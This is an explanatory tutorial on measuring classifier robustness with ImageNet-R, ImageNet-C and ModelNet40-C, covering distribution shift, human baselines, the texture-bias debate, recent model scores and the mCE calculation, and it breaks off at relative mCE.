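# Testing the robustness of image and point-cloud classifiers with ImageNet-R, ImageNet-C and ModelNet40-C

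## What it means to test a classifier on changed data

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, like "lighthouse" or "picket fence". It learns to do this from a training set, a large collection of correctly labeled examples. To find out how well it works, its developers run it on a test set, a second collection that they kept out of training, and count the mistakes. The error rate is the share of wrong answers, and accuracy is the share of correct ones, so an error rate of 24% means an accuracy of 76%.

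An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set, so it measures accuracy only on similar data. In use, classifiers are also given drawings, photographs taken in fog or with cheap cameras, and 3D scans with holes in them. Researchers have therefore built test sets that show familiar kinds of object in changed form, and they measure how far accuracy falls. Three of these sets are ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions), ImageNet-C (photographs with noise, blur and similar damage) and ModelNet40-C (damaged 3D shapes).

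### The data and the models

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C both take their classes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that dates from 2009. The version in common use has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, of which 590 are inanimate objects and 118 are breeds of dog. The ordinary test uses another 50,000 photographs, called the validation set.

The usual score is top-1 error, the share of images for which the classifier's single guess doesn't match the one label on file. This score can count a correct answer as an error, because some photographs have more than one correct label. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) found this in 18.2% of the 20,000 ImageNet validation photographs it examined. One of them has a gown and a bow tie in the foreground, but its label is "picket fence".

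ModelNet40 plays the same role for 3D shapes. It holds 12,311 objects in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing, according to *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models* (Fu, Kellman and Lu, 2025). The objects are CAD models, which are shapes drawn in design software. Researchers sample points, commonly 1,024, from the surface of each model, and the resulting list of 3D coordinates is a point cloud. These point clouds have no colour, and because they don't come from a physical scanner, they have no errors from dust or glare and no missing side.

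Most of the image classifiers tested are either convolutional networks or transformers. A convolutional network, such as the common baseline ResNet-50, passes small learned filters across the image, so its early layers respond to local detail such as edges and texture. A transformer cuts the image into patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence every other, so distant parts of the image can interact from the first layer. Both types have counterparts that work on point clouds.

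CLIP, a model from OpenAI, was trained differently, on 400 million images with accompanying text. It can sort pictures into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet's labels, so it is called a zero-shot model. The evaluator turns each class name into a caption and takes the caption that best fits the picture as CLIP's answer. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used "a picture of" followed by the class name.

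### Three kinds of accuracy

Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an input, *y* for its right label, and *D* for the distribution, meaning the source that supplies both the training examples and the ordinary test examples. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data on which somebody tests or uses it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C, set three quantities side by side. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that *f* gives the right label to an example drawn at random from *D*:

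$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

Corruption robustness is the same probability after damage to the input, averaged over many kinds of damage:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big(\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big)$$

Here *C* is a set of corruptions, and each corruption *c* turns a clean image into a degraded one. In principle, the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. Those frequencies vary by place. A camera on a foggy headland faces different conditions from one in a warehouse, so any single benchmark's weights will be wrong for some users.

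Adversarial robustness replaces the average with the worst case:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

Here δ is a change to the pixels, *b* is the budget that keeps the change small, and the minimum corresponds to the change that does the most harm. As written, the formula applies one δ to every image, but attackers usually compute a new one for each. The budgets can be tiny. In one of the attacks in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), no colour value could change by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255.

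Corruptions can be large and obvious, while adversarial changes must be small. Corruptions such as fog also don't depend on the classifier, whereas an attacker tailors δ to one classifier. Doing well on one kind of change doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) compared versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The more adversarial training a network had received, the more accuracy it lost to random degradations, and a 90-degree rotation produced a 50% drop. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found one adversarial defence that helped a good deal against small everyday perturbations.

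### One lighthouse, four tests

Suppose a classifier labels an ImageNet photograph of a lighthouse correctly, and an evaluator wants to know how much that success is worth.

The mildest test uses new images collected in the same way as the originals. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could to build a new test set, now known as ImageNetV2. A broad range of models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower in accuracy on it than on the original test set.

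For a second test the evaluator finds a cartoon of a lighthouse, the sort of picture that fills ImageNet-R. For a third, the evaluator goes back to the original photograph and runs a program that scatters random noise over it, as in ImageNet-C. The fourth uses a point cloud with half its points missing, as ModelNet40-C might supply. (ModelNet40 has no lighthouse class, so this one is imaginary. A lamp would do, and ModelNet40 does have lamps.)

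Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic if somebody modified existing images specifically to test robustness. The new photograph is therefore natural and the noisy one synthetic. The cartoon is also natural by this definition, because the artist was drawing a lighthouse, not altering a test image, and the tester collected the drawing as it was. Taori and colleagues don't discuss this case themselves, since none of their seven natural shifts was a set of drawings. They do count style transfer, in which an algorithm repaints ImageNet's test photographs in another style, as synthetic. A watercolour that somebody painted and a photograph that software turned into a watercolour may therefore be classified differently even if they look much alike.

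When a point cloud has missing points, the shift is synthetic if a program deleted them from a clean CAD shape, and natural if, for example, a surveyor scanned a lighthouse from a boat and the laser never reached the far side.

With a synthetic shift, the undamaged original still exists, so the evaluator can attribute any drop in accuracy to the damage. This is harder with a natural shift, because the object, viewpoint, background and style may all have changed together. However, natural shifts are closer to what classifiers encounter in use, and Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 models under 213 conditions, found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over to natural ones little or not at all.

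### Would a person still recognise it?

Every one of these tests assumes that people can still recognise the object. If nobody could tell that a noisy picture contains a lighthouse, a wrong answer from the classifier would prove very little. Taori and colleagues state this assumption openly. They chose natural test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, and inferred that an ideal classifier would show no substantial accuracy gap between the ordinary set and the shifted one. Hendrycks and Dietterich assumed, without testing it, that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people, and gave the example of how easily people handle new Instagram filters. Geirhos and colleagues objected in 2021 that most robustness datasets lacked human comparison data, and that near-perfect human accuracy on them could no longer be assumed.

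The evidence is best for new photographs. In an experiment by Shankar and colleagues, five people studied ImageNet's 1,000 classes at length, then labelled 1,000 images from the original validation set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2. Any correct label counted, not just the one recorded in the dataset. Each person's accuracy on the two sets agreed to within one point, while the models scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNetV2. All five people co-authored the paper, and three had reviewed the test images about half a year before. Memory is an unlikely explanation, however, because the two who had never seen the images showed the same pattern.

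Human accuracy depends on practice. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports a top-5 error of 5.1% for an annotator who had trained on 500 images and 12.0% for one who had trained on 100. In top-5 scoring, an answer counts as correct if any of five guesses is right.

There is much less evidence about cartoons. In the 2021 experiment, seven observers each sorted 800 sketches into 16 broad categories. People still did better than the models on five of the 17 shifted sets, including the sketches. That is encouraging, but sketches are only one kind of rendition, and 16 categories are far easier to tell apart than 1,000.

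Large studies disagree on whether people or models are better at classifying images damaged by noise and other corruptions. Geirhos, Medina Temme and Rauber (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people with three convolutional networks on twelve degradations, and people held up better on nearly all of them. A 2021 study with 90 observers and 85,120 trials found that the best models matched or beat people on most of its 17 test sets. Each image was shown for only 200 milliseconds, so people might have done better with more time. Shen and colleagues used the same short exposure with 7,718 people online, and spread 14 corruptions evenly over the whole range from no visible damage to total loss. Human accuracy fell slowly, then steeply after a turning point. No model matched people over the full range, but the three best models beat people under very heavy Gaussian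 noise. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, gave 19 observers 2.5 seconds per image on six deliberately strange distortions, and found that the best models matched or beat the best people.

The disagreement probably arises partly because the teams looked at different levels of distortion. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 2021 human data, treating each strength of each distortion as a separate condition, 65 in all. In 11 of them, people did not do significantly better than guessing among the 16 categories. In only 7 was their accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that on undistorted images. So the assumption is reasonable for mild distortion, an idealisation for moderate distortion, and false for the most extreme conditions.

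An image that people can't recognize may still contain the information needed to classify it. When Li and colleagues trained a model further on their own distortions, its accuracy on images rebuilt as mosaics of other pictures rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. Human recognition is therefore a convenient upper limit to assume, but models can sometimes exceed it.

There is good but partial evidence that people can recognise objects in thinned scans. Fu and colleagues showed 55 students rotating point clouds from ModelNet40 for three seconds each, with ten categories to choose from. With 20% of the points left, people were right 86.4% of the time. A convolution-based model's accuracy fell to 48.6%, while a transformer's was still 87.1%. But the points were removed at random, which leaves the object's outline intact. A scanner with a blocked view misses one whole side of the object, and that may be much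 harder for people too.

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) relied mainly on their own inspection of the damaged clouds for the other kinds of damage in ModelNet40-C. They also limited rotations to 15 degrees because, they argued, larger ones confuse people too.

A related assumption is that the original labels are correct. Some test sets keep only the images that models get wrong, and this filter also keeps mislabelled images. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports ImageNetV2 results for a group of 36 models that were not used in the filtering. They scored 72% on the whole set and 23% on the images kept by one such filter. They scored 45% on the filtered images with verified labels, so bad labels accounted for a fair part of the apparent difficulty.

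### What an evaluator has to settle

Five questions follow from all this, and it helps to take them in order, because each answer limits what the next one can mean.

1. Which shift is under test? A classifier that copes with noisy lighthouses may still fail on drawn ones.
2. What is the control? The error on cartoons means little without the error of the same model on ordinary photographs of the same classes.
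3. Which score? Raw error, error relative to a reference model, and accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict can put the same models in a different order.
4. What did the training data already contain? A model that learned from hundreds of millions of web images has very likely met cartoon lighthouses. Li and colleagues argue that most of ImageNet-C's corruptions are no longer new to such models either.
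5. What does the result say about use? A good score on simulated fog is some evidence about a camera on a real headland, and how much depends on the answers to the other four.

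## Testing an image classifier on renditions with ImageNet-R

ImageNet's annotators were told to select "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", so a classifier trained on ImageNet has seen roughly 1,300 photographs of lighthouses and hardly any drawings of them. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R (ImageNet-Renditions), a test set of the kinds of images this instruction excluded. It contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

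### How the collection came together

Most of the images come from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where the collectors searched for a class name paired with a style word, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Other style words included graffiti, embroidery, origami, plush object, tattoo and video game. These searches return many irrelevant pictures, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, picked out the renditions of the class using an adapted version of the sorting interface from ImageNetV2. Graduate students then checked the remaining images by hand and kept those whose label was correct and the only one that applied, which suits top-1 scoring.

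Hendrycks and colleagues gave several reasons for stopping at 200 classes. A few ImageNet classes already contain many renditions, such as triceratops, which they left out. Some objects are also much easier to find in drawn form. Strawberries, for example, are more common in art than radiators. Other classes are too alike. Annotators would have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier, and the collectors wanted wrong answers to be clearly wrong.

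The ImageNet-R class list still includes some hard distinctions. It has 31 dog breeds, including the toy poodle and the standard poodle, which differ mainly in size, and a cartoon may not show size. But most of the classes are popular, distinctive subjects such as goldfish, toucans, castles and pizzas. A good score on ImageNet-R is therefore stronger evidence about subjects that people like to draw than about subjects they rarely draw, such as radiators.

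ImageNet-R also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, an older test set with about 50,000 black-and-white drawings spread over all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks and colleagues used its drawings for ImageNet-R's 200 classes, after removing mirror-image duplicates, pitch-black images and everything under "pirate ship", which the earlier collectors had got wrong. At about 50 drawings per class, the 200 classes would supply about 10,000 before these removals, so drawings from ImageNet-Sketch could make up as much as a third of ImageNet-R.

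Scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are therefore not independent evidence. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) even describes ImageNet-Sketch as a subset of ImageNet-R in terms of content. The overlap is easy to miss in an average. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a family of image models from Meta, summarizes robustness as the mean accuracy on six test sets, including both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so line drawings count twice.

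### Running the test

The control for ImageNet-R is ImageNet-200, the ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. In the validation set that comes to 10,000 images. The evaluator runs the classifier on these, then runs the same classifier on ImageNet-R without any further training, and records both errors. The generalisation gap is the difference between them:

$$\text{gap} = \text{error on ImageNet-R} - \text{error on ImageNet-200}$$

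The full validation set is a poor control for ImageNet-R because it includes terriers and other similar-looking classes that ImageNet-R leaves out, and mistakes on those classes have nothing to do with renditions. ResNet-50's error is 63.9% on ImageNet-R, 23.9% on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 7.9% on ImageNet-200, which contains only the classes in ImageNet-R. The gap is therefore 40.0 points when measured against the full set and 56.0 points when measured against ImageNet-200.

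The classifier should also choose from the same classes in both runs. A standard ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 scores, one per class. The evaluator can take the highest of all 1,000 scores or the highest among the 200 classes in ImageNet-R. Suppose a cartoon lighthouse gets its highest score for "comic book", which is an ImageNet class but not one of the 200, and its second-highest for "lighthouse". The first rule gives "comic book", which is wrong, and the second gives "lighthouse", which is correct.

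The published ImageNet-R results probably let the classifier choose only among the 200 ImageNet-R classes. ResNet-50's error drops by two thirds between the full validation set and ImageNet-200, and easier classes alone would hardly explain so large a fall. Restricting the labels can change scores considerably. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, scored convolutional networks on a set of artificially altered images. On average, the networks named the object's shape correctly 4% of the time with all labels allowed and 20% of the time with a short list. The restriction is reasonable for testing whether a classifier can tell the 200 classes apart in drawings, but allowing all the labels is closer to actual use. Scores are hard to compare unless it is clear which labels were allowed.

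Zero-shot models add another choice, because the evaluator writes the captions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a study of how to protect such models against adversarial attacks, used "This is an artistic rendering of" plus the class name for ImageNet-R. It used "This is a photo of a" plus the class name for ordinary ImageNet photographs, and a caption mentioning a sketch for ImageNet-Sketch. The rendering and sketch captions give the model a hint that the image is not a photograph. ResNet-50 gets no such hint, and in use the next image could be a photograph or a rendition. The two error rates compared in the gap also come from different captions. Running ImageNet-R again with the photo caption would show how much of the score depends on the hint.

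Class names need the same care. ImageNet-R's list includes "boxer", "fly" and "Granny Smith". A caption about an artistic rendering of a boxer fits a painting of a prizefighter or a dog equally well. The same model will probably score better with "boxer dog" than with the bare name, so the write-up should include the class names along with the captions.

### A smaller gap can belong to a worse model

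One of the networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested was adversarially trained on images in which an attack had changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255.

| Network | Error on ImageNet-200 | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 points |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8% | 58.7% | 51.9 points |

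Judged only by the gap between accuracy on photographs and on renditions, the adversarially trained network is the most robust of the three, but it is also the least accurate on both. Out of 1,000 ordinary photographs, it labels 749 correctly, compared with 921 for the plain ResNet-50. Out of 1,000 renditions, it labels 314 correctly, compared with 361. Its gap is smaller than the plain network's only because adversarial training reduced the number of correct labels more on photographs (by 172) than on renditions (by 47).

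In the extreme case, a program that picks one of the 200 labels at random is wrong 99.5% of the time on both sets, so its gap is zero.

Dividing a network's accuracy on renditions by its ordinary accuracy can still rank a worse network higher. The plain ResNet-50 keeps 39% of its ordinary accuracy on renditions, while the worse, adversarially trained version keeps 42%.

ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same design, improves on ResNet-50, with lower error on both sets and a smaller gap between them. It makes sense to look at the ImageNet-R error first, and to compare gaps only between models with similar ImageNet-200 errors. Some of ResNet-152's gain on renditions may still be what its better ordinary accuracy would predict, and effective robustness is meant to separate out that part.

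### Do networks fail because they look for texture?

Hendrycks and colleagues cite older experiments in which people recognised scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs, and others in which chimpanzees recognised line drawings too. ResNet-50, however, misclassifies almost two thirds of the renditions in ImageNet-R.

The best-known explanation is the texture hypothesis, that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by surface pattern, while people recognise them mainly by shape. A network that recognises lighthouses by their painted masonry would therefore have little basis for classifying a plush one correctly.

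A network can reach high accuracy on ImageNet using texture alone. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) report results for networks that can only use small windows of the image and cannot relate distant parts to one another. Top-5 accuracy on the validation images was 70.0% with windows of 9 by 9 pixels and 86.4% with windows of 33 by 33 pixels, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

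To find out what ordinary networks use, the team first tested networks and people on black silhouettes and edge drawings, which remove texture. The networks did much worse than the people. This result is ambiguous in the same way as a bad score on ImageNet-R. The networks may have failed because they need texture, or because they had never seen silhouettes.

So they built a cue-conflict test from images that look fairly natural but whose shape and texture suggest different categories. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories, and 48 images of textures such as elephant skin. They chose only images that all four of their networks classified correctly. Style-transfer software then repainted the objects with the textures, producing 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked one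 of 16 category icons, having been told that there was no right or wrong answer.

The score, called shape bias, uses only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50 classified the elephant-skinned cat as an Indian elephant.

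Training on different images can change the preference for texture, even when the network's design stays the same. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the repainted images. Its shape bias was 81%.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ImageNet-R results as support for the texture hypothesis, since networks did poorly on pictures with unfamiliar textures and improved after training that distorts texture. But training on restyled images only reduced ResNet-50's ImageNet-R error from 63.9% to 58.5%. Either the training only partly removes the network's reliance on texture, or the errors also have other causes.

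### Whether shape bias predicts scores on renditions

If reliance on texture explains the failure, networks with a stronger shape bias should do better on renditions. Gavrikov and Keuper checked this with 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. They also excluded networks trained on outside data, so neither differences in architecture nor earlier exposure to renditions could explain the results. They ranked the networks by shape bias, measured on the cue-conflict images, and compared this ranking with the networks' rankings on several groups of tests. One group, which they call "concepts", averages accuracy on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a set of stylised photographs.

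Among the networks without adversarial training, shape bias correlated moderately with the concepts score. Among the adversarially trained networks, the concepts score peaked at a shape bias of about one half. In one series of networks trained against increasingly strong attacks, accuracy on ImageNet-R also rose and then fell, from 35.8% to 39.0% to 33.1%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped from 75.8% to 56.1%. Mild adversarial training can thus help a little on renditions, unlike the stronger training in the table above. Across the 48 networks, those with more shape bias tended to have lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

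Gavrikov and Keuper also looked at a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional images. It generally performed better than the plain ResNet-50 but had the same shape bias, 0.21.

They concluded that no single bias of this kind can explain how well a network generalises. But a training recipe changes many properties of a network at once, so a correlation across recipes can't establish causation. The concepts average also combines two overlapping test sets with a stylised set whose scores hardly correlated with the other benchmarks. Still, a strong version of the texture hypothesis would predict a much tighter link than they found. A stronger shape bias probably helps somewhat with renditions, but much of the difference between networks has other causes.

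### Disputes over the texture finding itself

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) questions whether the networks had a texture bias to begin with, and finds three faults in the cue-conflict test. The texture images also contained colours and bits of outline. The texture filled the whole picture, including the background, while the shape filled only part of it. The icons that people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards answering by shape.

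Their alternative weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They took 800 photographs in 16 categories. To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces and mostly keeps edges. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, meaning smaller parts such as a wheel or an ear. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks then classified the altered images. The table gives accuracy as a share of what the same person or network scored on the untouched photographs.

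| Viewer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 performed fairly well on images with little texture, but its accuracy collapsed when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP's pattern of results was the closest to that of humans.

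Comparisons between the columns are less reliable because the two treatments differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information in an image, while the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. Even a network that relied equally on both cues would therefore do worse on the shuffled images. Shuffling also adds false edges where the pieces meet, and the team acknowledges that such artefacts may affect the networks. Comparisons between the rows are more reliable because people and networks were tested on the same images. The basic ResNet-50's performance fell far more than people's when local shape was reduced, and it also fell more when texture was reduced.

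Kim and colleagues criticise both experiments. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in cue-conflict images, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures, so people could not reliably identify the texture in many of the images. Geirhos and colleagues had also noted that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard to recognise. Kim and colleagues also object to the shape-bias ratio, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right, though the second is far better at using both. They say the suppression experiment doesn't fully account for fine-grained texture and still relies on ratios.

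Their own test presents shape and texture separately, using shape-only images of ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and texture-only images of ten others, such as strawberries. The networks must choose among all the labels they learned. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks averaged 46% accuracy on the shape images and 63% on the texture images. The two sets contain different categories, so these figures don't prove that the networks prefer texture, but they do show that the networks can make considerable use of either cue by itself.

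These experiments support a narrower finding than the original one, that older ImageNet-trained convolutional networks rely on small-scale detail more than people do. Whether that detail counts as texture or local shape depends partly on how an experiment separates the two. A rendition usually changes both. A plush lighthouse, for example, has neither painted masonry nor a crisp railing around the lamp. None of these experiments separated texture from local shape in ImageNet-R's own images, so reliance on small-scale detail is a plausible but unproven explanation for ResNet-50's failure on them.

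### How recent models score

The strongest models of 2025 did far better than ResNet-50. The table below gives accuracy, so higher is better. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that standard models tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet shows objects in odd positions and settings.

| Model | Method | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
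| BASIC | zero-shot | 85.7% | 95.7% | 76.1% | 85.6% | 82.3% |
| CoCa | zero-shot | 86.3% | 96.5% | 77.6% | 90.2% | 82.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | zero-shot | 85.0% | 96.6% | 77.4% | 90.5% | 88.0% |
| Perception Encoder | zero-shot | 85.4% | 96.5% | 76.5% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| Franca | linear probe | 84.8% | 67.6% | 49.5% | 56.5% | 54.5% |
| DINOv2 | linear probe | 87.3% | 81.1% | 65.4% | 81.7% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | linear probe | 88.4% | 91.1% | 71.3% | 86.9% | 79.0% |
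| SigLIP 2 | linear probe | 89.1% | 92.2% | 71.8% | 84.6% | 78.6% |
| Perception Encoder | linear probe | 89.3% | 92.2% | 71.9% | 89.0% | 80.2% |

The zero-shot rows come from Bolya and colleagues and cover models trained on images paired with text, as CLIP was. The linear-probe rows come from *DINOv3* (2025), Meta's paper on the model of that name. In a linear probe, researchers freeze the network and train one additional layer on ImageNet's labelled photographs to turn the network's output into class labels. This lets them score models such as DINOv3, which learned from images alone and cannot match a picture to a caption.

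ImageNet-R no longer clearly separates the best zero-shot models, whose four scores lie within a point of one another. A difference of 0.1 points is 30 images out of 30,000, and chance can move a score at this level by about 0.2 points either way. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, ties with Perception Encoder from 2025. The same four models still differ by up to 7.0 points on ImageNet-A and 5.9 points on ObjectNet.

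ImageNet-R still separates models that learned from images alone. Franca and DINOv3 are 3.6 points apart on ordinary photographs and 23.5 points apart on renditions. It also separates small models, though it doesn't always rank them in the same order as other tests. Among zero-shot models with about 100 million parameters, SigLIP 2 scores higher than Perception Encoder on ImageNet-R (91.7% to 88.7%) but lower on ImageNet-A (55.0% to 62.4%).

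Perception Encoder labels 96.5% of the renditions correctly but only 85.4% of the ordinary photographs. The difference in classes almost certainly explains this, because the photographs cover all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including similar breeds of terrier, while the renditions cover only 200. Neither set of results includes accuracy on ImageNet-200, the ordinary photographs from those same 200 classes, so it is impossible to calculate the generalisation gap for any of these models or to tell how many of the remaining mistakes on renditions come from the change of style.

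Perception Encoder also scores differently with a linear probe than with captions, gaining 3.9 points on ordinary photographs but losing 4.3 on renditions. This may be because the probe is trained only on photographs and learns cues that drawings lack. The two tests may also have allowed different labels, but neither set of results includes the list. Zero-shot and linear-probe scores on ImageNet-R are therefore not comparable, even for the same network.

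A classifier with 96.5% accuracy still gets about 1,050 of the 30,000 renditions wrong. Some of those will be real failures. Others may be ambiguous images, such as a poodle whose size is unclear, or images with wrong labels that both rounds of checking missed. Nobody can tell how much room for improvement is left without carefully rechecking the labels.

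## Testing an image classifier on corrupted images with ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C tests a classifier on corrupted photographs, which Hendrycks and Dietterich made by running programs on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set. Each corrupted copy keeps the label of its original. If that label is wrong, the classifier's answers for both versions usually count as errors, so the wrong label has little effect on the comparison between them.

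### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

The programs apply 15 common corruptions, which fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, as in photographs taken in low light; shot noise, which arises because light comes in discrete particles; and impulse noise, a scatter of coloured specks that bit errors can cause.
- Blur: defocus blur; frosted glass blur; motion blur, from a fast-moving camera; and zoom blur, from a camera that moves rapidly towards the object.
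- Weather: snow; frost, meaning ice crystals on a lens or window; fog; and brightness.
- Digital: contrast; elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions; pixelation; and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions is applied at five severities. The mildest can be hard to notice, while the strongest can nearly hide the object. This produces 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Where possible, the random part of a corruption differs from image to image, so the fog pattern, for example, is not the same in every photograph. ModelNet40-C later used the same layout for point clouds.

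Gaussian noise is the simplest corruption to compute. The program scales the colour values to between 0 and 1, adds an independent random number to each from a bell curve centred on zero, and clips the results to that range. Higher severities use a wider bell curve. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a mid-grey value of 0.5 usually ends up between 0.3 and 0.7.

To add fog, the program first generates a cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm, a method for drawing random terrain. The algorithm starts with random values at the four corners of a square. It sets the centre to the average of the corners plus a random offset, then does the same for the middle of each edge. This divides the square into four smaller ones, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on each with smaller offsets until every pixel has a value. The finished pattern has large soft patches with finer wisps inside them.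 The program adds it to the photograph as a pale haze.

Pixelation shrinks the photograph to a coarser grid and then enlarges it to its original size. Shrinking the width and height to a quarter turns each 4×4 block of pixels into a single colour, and any detail inside the block is lost.

### From error rates to mCE

The score starts from ordinary top-1 errors. Write *E* with the subscripts *s* and *c* for a classifier's error on corruption *c* at severity *s*, and *A* for the error of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, on the same images. The evaluator adds up the classifier's five errors for one corruption and divides by the sum of AlexNet's five. The result is the corruption error, or CE:

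$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{E_{1,c}+E_{2,c}+E_{3,c}+E_{4,c}+E_{5,c}}{A_{1,c}+A_{2,c}+A_{3,c}+A_{4,c}+A_{5,c}}$$

Papers usually multiply the ratio by 100. The mean corruption error, mCE, is the plain average of the 15 values:

$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\text{CE}_c$$

The table shows the calculation for ResNet-50. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the two middle columns. Multiplying them gives the last column, which is approximate because the CEs are rounded.

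| Corruption | AlexNet, average error | ResNet-50, CE | ResNet-50, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 71% |
| Shot noise | 89.4% | 82 | 73% |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 83 | 77% |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75 | 62% |
| Frosted glass blur | 82.6% | 89 | 74% |
| Motion blur | 78.6% | 78 | 61% |
| Zoom blur | 79.8% | 80 | 64% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 78 | 68% |
| Frost | 82.7% | 75 | 62% |
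| Fog | 81.9% | 66 | 54% |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32% |
| Contrast | 85.3% | 71 | 61% |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6% | 85 | 55% |
| Pixelation | 71.8% | 77 | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 47% |

The 15 CEs add up to 1,153, so their mean is 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7, and the difference comes from rounding. The mCE is different from ResNet-50's error rate, which is about 61% on the corrupted images and 23.9% on the undamaged photographs.

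Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives easy and hard corruptions similar weight. Without it, impulse noise would count for far more than brightness, because every network makes more mistakes on it. The division also means that a one-point cut in the error on brightness lowers that CE by 1.8, while a one-point cut on impulse noise lowers its CE by 1.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any reference model will do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is the average error.

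AlexNet scores 100 by definition, so a network that scores above 100 does worse than AlexNet. SqueezeNet, a small network, has an mCE of 104.4, although its error rate on clean photographs is slightly lower than AlexNet's (41.8% against 43.5%). SqueezeNet's CE for JPEG compression is 134.

### Relative mCE

A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate in general. Relative mCE therefore compares how much error each network adds when the images are damaged:

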